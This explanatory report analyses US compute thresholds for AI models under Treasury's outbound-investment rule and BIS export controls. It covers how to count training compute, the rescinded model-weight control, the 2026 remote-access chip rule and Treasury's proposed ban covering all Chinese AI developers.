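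The table contains no model from 2026. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is Grok 4's, from July 2025. Later models are more capable, but a model's capability is not enough to determine how many operations its training used, and the developers of leading closed models seldom publish the inputs to the formula.

### How many models have passed 10^25 and 10^26

Epoch AI lists 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 operations to train, and it names no biological model among them. Another 22 models are probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI could not rule out that they reached it. The list appears to end in mid-2025, so the number at the end of 2026 must be higher.

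Four of the 33 models are Chinese: Doubao-pro, Pangu Ultra, and two versions of GLM-4, both of which the Beijing company Zhipu released in 2024, before Treasury finished its rule. Treasury's claim that its prohibition thresholds covered a number of Chinese models is therefore plausible for the general threshold, though the number was evidently small.

Only two models on the list, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above the Commerce threshold of 10^26 operations. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10^26, but Epoch AI calls it speculative and thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Grok 4, which is not on the list, brings the total to three.

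A separate Epoch AI analysis in 2025 extrapolated earlier trends and projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Developers may have trained fewer very large models than the trend implied, or they may have trained them without publishing enough for outsiders to tell. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives some support to the first explanation. It describes companies using large amounts of compute on experiments to find more efficient training methods before committing to a long run.

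The counts also depend on estimates of uneven quality. Epoch AI rates nine of its 33 entries as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. Eight of the speculative entries, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate. Epoch AI included them because of their performance and their developers' access to chips.

### Mixture-of-experts models and 8-bit arithmetic

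DeepSeek-V3 is a "mixture of experts" model. Most of its layers contain small networks called experts: one shared expert that processes every token, and 256 routed experts that each process only some tokens. For each token, the layer scores how well every routed expert matches it, runs the eight with the highest scores, and combines their results with those of the shared expert. The other 248 routed experts do no computation for that token.

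Putting all 671 billion parameters into the formula would give 6.0 × 10^25 operations, six times the prohibition threshold, instead of 3.3 × 10^24. The smaller figure is the right one under Part 850, because the rule refers to the computing power used in training and an idle expert uses almost none. But the U.S. Department of the Treasury's rule contains no counting method. It describes what to count only as "computational operations (e.g., integer or floating-point operations)", so investors have to work this out themselves.

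The Commerce entry gave more guidance, requiring developers to count the operations for all relevant layers. Its example was a layer in which every connection is active. By the same logic, the count for a mixture-of-experts model would also be based on its active parameters.

DeepSeek-V3's design weakens the link between compute and capability, since it lets a model store more knowledge without doing more arithmetic on each token. The model took less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, but DeepSeek reported that its base version was the strongest open base model then available, especially at mathematics and programming. If two Chinese companies had trained these models, Treasury would have banned investment only in the one that trained Llama 3.1 405B, the weaker model by DeepSeek's account.

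DeepSeek also saved money by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, while many developers used 16-bit ones. Such coarse rounding can spoil a training run, but the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* found that the error measure used in training stayed within 0.25 per cent of its 16-bit value in smaller comparison runs.

Under Treasury's wording, an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one. The same is true of the Commerce entry, which required developers to count operations "regardless of the implementation". The choice of precision has no direct effect on a model's total, but lower precision can bring a company to a threshold sooner. If a chip does 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, it needs half the time to reach the same total. Counting this way seems right if the aim is to estimate capability, since DeepSeek's comparison suggests that lower-precision operations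 trained the model almost as well as higher-precision ones.

Commerce measures chips differently. Total processing performance multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't raise a chip's score. Applying that method to models would count each of DeepSeek's 8-bit operations as half a 16-bit operation and give a lower total. Converting between the chip measure and the model measure requires knowing the precision of the operations.

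### Reinforcement learning

DeepSeek-V3 received little reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own successful attempts at problems. Its entire post-training, which also included training on example answers, took 5,000 of the 2.8 million chip-hours used to train the model, or about 0.2 per cent.

Developers of later "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, used much more compute outside the main training run. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic suggested in early 2025 that they could sustain their rate of growth in reinforcement learning for only one or two years before reaching the limits of their hardware. The six-operation formula omits this additional compute when applied only to the main run.

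Training compute is hard to count when a model generates its own training data, because much of the computing goes into generating attempts that the developer may discard. For example, a company might continue training a model like DeepSeek-V3 by having it generate 80 trillion tokens of attempts and training it on the best tenth.

- The original training took 3.3 × 10^24 operations.
- Writing the attempts takes two operations per active parameter per token, or 5.9 × 10^24.
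- Training on 8 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^24.

If generating the attempts counts as training, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 operations and Americans may not invest. If only the training on selected attempts counts, the total is 5.1 × 10^24 and they may invest, provided they report the deal. The Commerce entry covered "all steps" in pre-training and later training, which most naturally includes generating the attempts. Part 850 refers to a system "trained using" a quantity of computing power. One could argue that this includes generating the attempts, because the model cannot learn from them until they exist, or that it excludes this step, because generating text is use of a model and not training. Treasury has not settled this question in the rule.

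Commerce also set a separate limit on later training by data-centre companies with advance approval, which it called validated end users. According to AGORA's copy of the text, outside the listed countries these companies could not train a 4E091 model without permission, but they could fine-tune one if this took no more than 25 per cent of the operations in the model's original training. For a model the size of Grok-3, that limit is about 1.15 × 10^26 operations, which is more than the amount of training that brought a model under control.

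### Distillation and synthetic data

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. In the usual commercial version, a developer sends the teacher many questions, collects its answers and any reasoning it shows, discards poor answers and trains the student to produce similar text. The student learns from these examples how to check its own steps or abandon a bad approach, so it doesn't have to discover this by trial and error.

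Distillation takes very little computing because most of the computing behind the student's gains went into training the teacher. Suppose a company collects a million answers from the teacher, averaging 5,000 tokens each, for a total of 5 billion tokens. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on them takes 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^9), or 9 × 10^20 operations. That is less than a hundredth of Treasury's notification threshold. If the student had already taken 9 × 10^23 operations to train, distillation adds a thousandth to that total.

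During post-training, DeepSeek used outputs from its own R1 series of models to teach DeepSeek-V3 to reason, and reported a notable improvement. This stage took about 0.2 per cent of the model's total training chip-hours.

Because of its ten per cent minimum, the Commerce note on synthetic data would have covered a student model trained mostly on another model's text, but not distillation of reasoning, which can work with a far smaller share. A closed student trained with 9 × 10^25 operations could have learned from a closed teacher many times larger and stayed outside the entry.

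Treasury, by contrast, said that the teacher's training compute counts and mentioned no minimum share. On a literal reading, the 30-billion-parameter student is notifiable if its teacher is DeepSeek-V3, since the total is about 4.2 × 10^24. If the teacher is Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Epoch AI puts at about 3.6 × 10^25, Americans may not invest, even though the student might be equally good in both cases.

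The broad reading is also hard to apply consistently. Web pages now contain so much chatbot-written text that almost any new language model learns something from older ones. Treasury presumably did not mean to add the compute of every chatbot whose answers appear online, but it gave no rule for when a model counts as having learned from another. A start-up that had used a competitor's model against its terms of service would also have a strong reason not to tell an investor.

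In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". The six included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is not in itself illegal, and developers everywhere use it on their own models, as DeepSeek did with R1. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models.

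In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had caught up as far as they had. But two people who knew the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one of several factors. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July.

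DeepSeek-V3 offers some evidence for the second view, at least for 2024. The company described in detail the engineering behind its savings from a mixture of experts and 8-bit arithmetic, and other developers could examine the published model. This evidence does not show what went into the model's training data, or what any of the six companies did later. If the official is right, a Chinese model's training compute is a poor guide to its ability, because much of that ability came from computing done in America.

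### Computing spent on answers

A developer can also improve a model's results after training by letting it work longer on each question. A model with 37 billion active parameters needs about 7.4 × 10^10 operations to write one token. A direct answer of 500 tokens takes 3.7 × 10^13 operations, and a solution of 50,000 tokens takes a hundred times as many. The developer can also have the model try the same problem repeatedly and select the best attempt.

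Neither rule counts the operations used to run a model after training, since both count only training. A service that generated a trillion tokens a day with a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would use more operations in about 45 days than the main training run took. But if a developer saves some of the answers and trains on them, part of the work of generating them may count toward the total as synthetic data.

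Commerce deliberately did not restrict this use. Under AGORA's copy of its conditions for approved data-centre companies, limits on API access or on renting out computing power to run models would apply only if the government placed equivalent restrictions on computing resources in the United States.

The thresholds don't count the compute used to run a model, which matters more as companies run models as agents for hours at a time. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity as a whole. If two companies have the same model, they have the same legal status, even though the one with many more chips can do far more with it.

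### Training runs that outsiders cannot see

If a developer publishes neither the size of its model nor the amount of training data, outsiders may be able to estimate training compute from the number of chips and the length of the run. If they can't, they can estimate it from test scores. For each test, Epoch AI fits a curve relating compute to scores for models with known compute, then uses the curve to find the compute that a new model's score implies. Its estimate is the median across the tests.

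To test this method, Epoch AI left out models whose compute it knew and estimated their compute from the remaining models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, ranging from 1.1 to 5.0. For Qwen2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 operations, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. An investor who relied on that estimate would have concluded that the deal was illegal, when it only had to be reported. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was more than four times too high but still fell between the two thresholds.

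The error is sometimes systematic. A developer with better methods gets higher scores from the same compute, so the curve overestimates how much compute the developer used. Epoch AI tried to reduce this error by comparing models only with others that were reasonably efficient. It did not use the method for reasoning models such as o1, because the time they spend on each answer raises their scores without additional training.

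Even a fully open developer's compute figures may leave out work that contributed to the model. DeepSeek's chip-hours exclude its earlier research and the trial runs in which it compared designs. According to Transformer, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas said on a podcast that such experiments are essential before a company commits to a long and expensive run. A company might use 10^25 operations to find a good method and 5 × 10^24 to train the final model with it. Both rules appear to count only the second number, since the abandoned models' weights are not part of the finished system. Neither rule specifies what happens when a run goes wrong and the developer returns to an earlier copy. That question didn't arise for DeepSeek, which reported no such interruption.

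These gaps affect the two rules differently. Under the Commerce entry, the exporter was normally the developer and could consult its own records. Treasury placed the duty on investors, who often must rely on what the target company chooses to tell them. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* defines a "large-scale" model using 10^23 operations, the same number as Treasury's notification threshold, but states that limited public information restricts its coverage. An investor therefore can't treat a company's absence from such a database as evidence that its models are small.

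### The argument among researchers

While Treasury was writing its rule, Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the compute thresholds then in use were shortsighted and likely to fail. She described the relationship between compute and risk as uncertain and changing quickly. Better data and methods were allowing smaller models to outperform much larger ones, and techniques applied after training could add capability that a count of training compute leaves out. If governments used compute at all, she wanted them to adjust the thresholds as the field changed and to use other measures of risk as well.

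In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued for a more limited use of compute, as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. They argued that compute correlates with capability and that a developer can know it before training starts. But they accepted that it is an imperfect proxy for risk, and said it should not by itself determine what restrictions apply.

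Neither position supports a fixed compute threshold as the final test. Treasury's notification threshold resembles Heim and Koessler's filter, but its prohibition at 10^25 operations does not, because an investor who learns that a Chinese model is above that threshold may not proceed, and there is no further test of what the model can do.

Evidence since 2024 has mostly strengthened the case against a sharp compute boundary. DeepSeek-V3 outperformed an open model trained with more than eleven times its compute. Transformer reported that Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Epoch AI's test of its own estimates still supports a rough correlation among models of similar efficiency. An average error of a factor of 2.2 is small enough to sort models into groups a hundred times apart, but too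 large to reliably determine which side of 10^25 operations a model such as Qwen2.5 72B falls on.

DeepSeek-V3 also exposed a weakness in the Commerce threshold, which was to rise as open models improved. Its developer had published a method that used 3.3 × 10^24 operations to roughly match GPT-4o, according to the developer's own tests. Because the rise depended on the compute needed to match the best open model, an efficient open model did not raise the threshold above 10^26. Open models could therefore have caught up with closed ones while American companies still needed licences to export their closed models.

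Fixed thresholds also become outdated quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a threshold equal to the largest training run today would be only a tenth of the largest run in about 17 months. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would be trained with more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 with more than 10^26. They forecast that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run to date would instead cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

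A moving threshold like this would suit an export control meant to protect only the most advanced models, but it would work badly for Treasury's outbound-investment rule. The largest training run, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. A tenth of that is 5 × 10^25, and all four Chinese models on Epoch AI's list fall below it. Each time an American company trained a larger model, the threshold would rise, and some Chinese developers trying to catch up would become open to American investors again.

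## The end of the model-weight control and the new limits on rented computing power

BIS gave up enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with it. The entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091, stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS deleted it through an interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips (91 FR 74970). The interim final rule also introduced a compute threshold based on the computing power a data centre makes available to Chinese companies, whatever they use it for, rather than the amount used to train a model.

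### The May 2025 announcement

BIS called the policies behind the AI Diffusion Rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said it wanted the United States to stay ahead in AI. It also objected that the rule burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. These objections were to the rule as a whole, which mostly concerned chips, and BIS gave no separate reason for dropping the control on weights.

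Commerce published two versions of the announcement. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared them a year later in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). On its web page, Commerce "announced" a rescission, but in a PDF dated a day earlier it only "initiated" one. The PDF was more accurate, because an agency has to issue a new rule to remove an old one, and BIS had not issued one.

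### Eighteen months on the books

BIS withdrew its follow-up rule from White House review in March 2026, about two weeks after submitting it, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

By then Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, had asked GAO whether the 2025 announcement was itself a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect, and Congress can vote to cancel it. BIS had not sent the announcement to Congress.

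Commerce argued that the announcement was only the first step towards a rescission, and that the part about enforcement merely told the public how officials would use their discretion. GAO accepted the first point but rejected the second. BIS had not presented its decision to stop enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule as a draft or asked for comments on it. The decision suspended every exporter's licensing duties at once, and GAO concluded that it was itself a rule, which BIS should have sent to Congress. GAO also confirmed that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect.

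GAO cannot compel an agency to act on such a decision, and BIS still did not enforce the rule. But exporters now had an official finding that the duties still existed. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised companies that exported advanced chips or covered model weights to keep checking their transactions against the rule. The government has five years to bring a case over an export violation. General Prohibition 10 also restricts dealings in an item by anyone who knows it was involved in an earlier violation, so a company that received the weights could also be at risk. Pillsbury thought exporters could arguably defend themselves by pointing to BIS's promise not to enforce the rule.

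For weights, the danger was probably confined to a handful of companies, since Epoch AI's 2025 estimates put only three models above 10^26 operations.

Since November 2023, chip exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips are going to a third country. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement into a new section as part of its worldwide licensing system. When BIS stopped enforcing that system, exporters asked whether the requirement had lapsed too. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, states that it remains in force.

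### The arguments over dropping the control

BIS abandoned the rule amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The list of favoured places included only ten of the European Union's 27 members, which helps explain the allies' protests. A Polish or Portuguese company seeking a copy of a controlled American model would have faced the same presumption of denial as a Brazilian one, although Poland and Portugal are in NATO. The American developer could have offered the company online access, but a bank or hospital that insisted on running the model on its own machines would probably have turned to an open-weight model.

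The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had itself made the case for protecting weights. In January 2025 it determined that the new controls were necessary for national security and described their purpose as a "trusted technology ecosystem", Morrison Foerster reported. A licence requirement does not prevent theft, but the rule's security conditions for data centres abroad might have, and BIS removed those as well. Developers still have strong commercial reasons to guard their models, but they would suffer only part of the harm if a foreign intelligence service stole one, so they may spend less on security than the public would want.

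When the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, it did not withdraw its prediction that the next generation of models would be much more dangerous. In the summary of the November 2026 rule, the bureau said only that it had never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule and was now formalising the rescission.

Elsewhere in the same document, BIS warned that advanced models could help an adversary develop weapons of mass destruction, conduct cyber-espionage and spread disinformation. That warning is hard to square with removing the only entry for such models. The best defence of the removal is that anyone who obtains the weights still needs chips to run them, which BIS controls. But running a model takes far less computing than training it, so a country with too few chips to train a leading model may have plenty to run one.

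### What still restricts exports of weights

The main changes that Morrison Foerster lists in the November rule concern chips, chipmaking and data centres, and include no new control on weights. The remaining limits on weights are the general restrictions in Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations. These depend on who receives an item and what they will do with it, and they can apply to items with no entry of their own on the control list. A US company generally needs a licence to send closed weights to a company on the Entity List. It also needs one if it knows that the recipient will use them for Chinese military intelligence or for weapons of mass destruction. The regulations do not cover published weights.

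An American company with a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations might want to sell a copy to a private software firm in Shanghai that is not on any US list. Under 4E091, the company would have needed a licence and should have expected a refusal. It now needs one only if some other restriction applies, and there may be none if the buyer gives a believable civilian purpose. In that case, the sale depends on whether the company wants to make it, and developers of leading closed models have seldom wanted to make such sales.

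On the day it announced the end of enforcement, BIS (2025) also issued a policy statement on training AI models for military-intelligence purposes or weapons of mass destruction. It warned that three activities may need a licence if the person involved has "knowledge" that a model will serve such a purpose:

- exporting advanced chips to a cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train the model for a company with its headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country
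- turning over chips already in a data centre to such training
- giving support or services to such training as a US person

The statement has no compute threshold, so it can apply to a small model for designing pathogens. It also has the usual weakness of an end-use test, since a Chinese customer working for military intelligence is unlikely to disclose this to a data centre in Malaysia. BIS warned companies not to "self-blind" and published a list of warning signs. It added that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for such training even if they had broken no rule.

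The statement covers chips and services used in training. It does not mention the export of a finished model's weights, so it did not replace 4E091.

### Why renting out chips was not an export

In January 2009 BIS published an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud service was not subject to the export regulations, and it confirmed this position in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, describes these opinions along with a similar one on software. A foreign customer could use a program on an American server without this counting as an "export", as long as the customer could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

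BIS reasoned that an export requires something to leave a country. When a customer in Shanghai rents chips in Norway, the customer sends data and receives results, but the chips stay in Norway. This reasoning was sensible when BIS wrote the opinions, because the cloud business mostly hosted websites and office software. It left a large gap after the United States began restricting advanced chips in October 2022. A Chinese company that could not buy 10,000 advanced chips could rent them from a data centre abroad and train the same model.

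The AI Diffusion Rule had narrowed that gap through its red flag for cloud providers whose foreign customers trained 4E091 models. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* describes this as in effect a restriction on cloud services for Chinese companies, and notes that the gap appeared to reopen when BIS rescinded the rule and its control on models.

### The 12,000,000 TPP test

Under BIS's opinions, renting out computing power is not in itself an export, and BIS kept that principle in November 2026. The new section 744.24 instead makes the rental a reason to require a licence for the chips.

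Anyone who exports or reexports advanced chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP) to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. A company counts as based there if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. BIS will decide applications case by case.

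The restriction applies wherever the data centre is, with what appears to be one large exception, the United States. It covers a data centre in Norway with Chinese customers, for example, although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as a restriction on data centres in embargoed countries. The licence requirement applies to exports, reexports and transfers abroad, so it does not seem to cover an American data centre that rents out chips bought domestically.

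The requirement continues after the chips arrive. If a Norwegian operator buys 5,000 chips for European customers and two years later rents 2,000 of them to a company in Beijing, it needs a licence at that point, even though the chips have not moved. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the operator took no part in the original export. A server maker also cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign product. The regulations often exempt foreign goods that contain only a small share of controlled American content, but that exemption does not apply here.

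An operator also has to add up the capacity of "linked data centres", meaning sites that work as a single whole by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. For example, a company might rent out 500 Nvidia H100 chips to a Chinese customer at each of two sites. Each site provides about 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold. If the sites are linked, the total is 15.8 million and the licence requirement applies. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

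The Bureau of Industry and Security is less clear about whose use the operator should add up, referring in one passage to computing power for "an entity" from an embargoed country and in another to "companies". Ten unrelated Chinese start-ups that each rent 100 H100s would together exceed the threshold, but none would come near it alone.

The operator must identify its customers and anyone who directly or indirectly owns or controls them, which can be harder than counting chips. Butterfly Effect, the company behind Manus, is headquartered in Singapore, and most of its investors are Chinese. It may fall outside a test based on headquarters if no single Chinese company is its parent, but Treasury would treat it as Chinese if its Chinese investors held half the shares.

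### From chips to training runs

Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. It takes 759 of these chips to exceed 12,000,000 TPP. If the chips were twice as fast, about half as many would exceed the threshold.

Dividing the threshold of 12,000,000 by 16 bits gives a maximum speed of 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. Training runs never reach their chips' maximum speed, because the chips spend part of the time waiting for data and for each other. Meta reported using 38 to 43 per cent of its chips' maximum when it trained Llama 3.1 405B, so 40 per cent is a fair assumption. That leaves 3 × 10^17 useful operations a second for training.

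| Training total | Time with 16-bit arithmetic | Time with 8-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 operations | 4 days | 2 days |
| 10^24 | 39 days | 19 days |
| 10^25 | 13 months | 6 months |
| 10^26 | 10.6 years | 5.3 years |

The 8-bit column optimistically assumes that the chips work twice as fast and stay just as busy. DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in 8-bit form, yet averaged only about 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, slightly less than the rate assumed here for 16-bit arithmetic.

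DeepSeek's records provide a better check. According to them, training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have about the same rating as the H100. A Chinese developer could therefore repeat that training on 758 rented H100s in about five months, and the data centre would need no licence under section 744.24. In a little over a year, the developer could use the same chips to train a model large enough for Treasury to ban American investment in the company. A model the size of Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 operations, would take more than fifty years.

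The threshold therefore keeps Chinese companies from renting enough computing power at one site to train the very largest models, but still allows substantial work. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let certain approved operators install 633 million TPP in a single country in early 2025, more than fifty times the threshold.

### Measuring capacity instead of a finished model

Training compute is capacity multiplied by time, and the new test measures only capacity. Renting 8,000 H100s for one day exceeds the threshold more than tenfold but provides less than 3 × 10^23 operations, while renting 750 for two years stays below it and provides nearly 2 × 10^25. The capacity limit still matters to a developer in a hurry, because methods improve so quickly that few would want to spend two years on one model.

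The main advantage of counting capacity is that a data centre operator already knows how many chips it rents out. It doesn't have to find out how many tokens a customer trained on, whether discarded attempts count, or how much compute went into somebody else's teacher model. Those questions made the older thresholds hard to apply. A count of capacity also works before training starts, when a licensing decision can still prevent it.

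The limits on rented computing power also cover running models. BIS wrote that it wanted to limit computing power used for "training or running" advanced models, whereas 4E091 and Treasury's thresholds count only training. But the limit on running is high. At a tenth of their maximum speed, 758 H100s could produce about a million tokens a second with a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, enough to serve a great many users or agents.

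Because the test is so simple, it also covers work unrelated to advanced AI. A Chinese carmaker that rents 1,000 H100s to simulate crashes is above the threshold. The limit applies to each data centre or linked group, so a developer could stay below the threshold by renting 750 chips from each of ten unconnected operators. Training a single model across them would be difficult, because the chips have to exchange results constantly over fast connections, and if the developer connected the sites, they might count as linked. The developer could still use the sites separately to test ideas, generate synthetic data or answer customers' questions.

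Better training methods weaken this test too. The same 758 chips will produce a stronger model in 2028 than in 2026, so BIS will have to lower the threshold if it wants to keep the limit at the same level of capability.

### Recommender systems and the 90-day deadline

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to predict what each customer will want to buy or watch. It reasoned that they do not pose the same threat to national security. These systems use a lot of computing power, so without the exemption many ordinary Chinese internet businesses would have lost access to foreign data centres or needed a licence to keep it.

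The exemption again makes the rule depend on what the chips are used for. ByteDance, for example, runs video apps that depend on recommendations, and it also trained the Doubao-pro language model. An operator that rents it 5,000 chips for recommendations can easily count them, but must also have a way to know that ByteDance isn't using them to train a chatbot as well.

The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres that were already providing more than the threshold to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that miss the deadline will "face future export restrictions", which could mean that continuing is itself a violation or only that it gives BIS a reason to refuse them chips later. Morrison Foerster also raises the question of how the deadline interacts with the recommender exemption. The more natural reading is that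 an operator whose Chinese customers run only recommender systems needs no licence, so the deadline does not apply to it.

Other parts of the rule also address diversion. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company or its subsidiary and the exporter files reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security threatened consequences, possibly including import restrictions, for countries that tolerate evasion.

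### First reactions and points open to comment

Representative John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule on the day of its release. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he called it an important step that would help protect America's lead in AI. He did not mention that the rule also removed the control on model weights.

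In an unusual arrangement, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, according to BIS's press release (BIS, 2026). Less than four weeks earlier, Treasury had proposed dropping compute thresholds from its own investment rule.

Lawyers have been more critical. Morrison Foerster said BIS had made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier rentals to Chinese companies. The dispute matters to operators that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions, because they had good reason to think such rentals were lawful. In its alert, Wiley argues that the rule narrows those opinions considerably without overturning them.

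BIS issued the rule without asking for comments first, but will accept them until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the size of the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be key subjects of the comments, and advises companies to consider raising their concerns directly or through trade associations. The comment period ends 29 days before existing providers must have their licences, so many of these providers will have to apply under the present threshold even if BIS agrees to change it.

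## Treasury's 2026 proposal to ban investment in developers of any AI system

On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed Part 851, a rule that would bar Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, regardless of its purpose or how much computing was used to train it. Part 850, which uses end-use tests and compute thresholds, remains the law until a final version of the new rule takes effect.

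### What Congress decided and what it left to Treasury

Treasury wrote the proposal to carry out the COINS Act, which Congress passed in December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. The Act lists five sectors: semiconductors and microelectronics, AI, quantum information technologies, high-performance computing and supercomputing, and hypersonic systems, which travel at more than five times the speed of sound. It also extends the programme beyond China to Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* (Stan, 2026) notes that the list of countries also includes Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro, but that Treasury does not think Venezuela meets the definition today.

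The Act refers to the AI sector only in general terms, as "artificial intelligence systems". The Treasury Secretary may set the technical parameters that make a technology in any of the five sectors prohibited or notifiable, according to Treasury's press release, which Newsroom America reprinted as *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026). Steptoe says this gives the executive branch significant latitude.

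Opponents of the proposal could argue that a power to set technical parameters is a power to distinguish some AI systems from others, and that a ban covering all of them sets no parameter. Treasury could reply that the Act lets it set parameters broad enough to cover the whole sector. That reply seems plausible given the latitude Steptoe describes, but an investor who wants to challenge the rule in court could start with the opponents' argument.

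Congress also let the Secretary add technologies that enable a country of concern's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. The Secretary must first consult congressional committees and take public comment. Treasury proposes to use this power to add biotechnology, which would partly overlap with AI because the proposed bans include bioinformatics tools, which analyse biological data and increasingly use trained models.

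### The definition of an "SI system"

The proposal replaces the term "AI system" with "super intelligence system", or "SI system", following the president's September order. Rhodium Group reports that the definition covers anything that runs on a model, including agent software, humanoid and industrial robots, autonomous vehicles and drones.

Part 850's definition of an AI system was already very wide, although Rhodium Group contrasts Part 851's breadth with the older rule, which never defined "control of robotic systems". Under Part 850, any software or hardware that runs wholly or partly on an AI system is itself an AI system, so a drone that steers with a trained model has met that definition since January 2025. But investors in the drone's developer had no duties unless the drone also met an end-use or compute test. Part 851 would remove those tests.

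| Question | Part 850, in force now | Proposed Part 851 |
|---|---|---|
| Does a product count if it runs on a model? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the system's purpose matter? | Yes. Military, intelligence and mass-surveillance uses can lead to a ban, and four other uses to a duty to report | No |
| Does training compute matter? | Yes. The duty to report starts above 10^23 operations and the ban above 10^25, or 10^24 for mainly biological data | No |
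| Can an investor report an AI deal and go ahead? | Yes, if the deal is notifiable | No |
| Which countries are covered? | China, including Hong Kong and Macau | China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia |

The only case Treasury has penalised so far involved Amidi's investment in the robot-software developer Noematrix. The deal would have been lawful if Amidi had reported it on time, but the proposal would make such a deal illegal even if reported.

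Dropping the thresholds would also end the separate treatment of biological models. Today, investors in a Chinese company that trains a protein model with 5 × 10^22 operations for an ordinary drug project have no compute-based duty. Part 851 would ban them from investing in the company because it develops an SI system, and possibly also because it is a biotechnology company.

### Why "develop" would matter more

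The U.S. Department of the Treasury says the proposal adopts definitions and concepts from Part 850 where they are consistent with the COINS Act. But the proposal would drop the tests based on a system's purpose and compute, so most disputes about AI companies would be about whether a company develops a system or merely uses one. How the final rule treats customisation will therefore matter at least as much as its definition of an SI system.

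Under Part 850, a company does not become a developer just by fine-tuning another firm's model for its own internal, non-commercial use. This exclusion does not cover models that a company trains from scratch, but small ones fall below the thresholds anyway. If a rule without thresholds kept the same wording, Americans would be barred from investing in a restaurant chain that trained a tiny forecasting model from scratch, even though a rival that fine-tuned a huge language model to plan its purchases could use the exclusion.

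If the final rule has no exclusion for internal use, it would treat both chains as developers, along with a hospital that trains a model to predict missed appointments and a bank that builds its own fraud detector. The ban would then apply to a large part of China's private economy, most of which does not sell AI.

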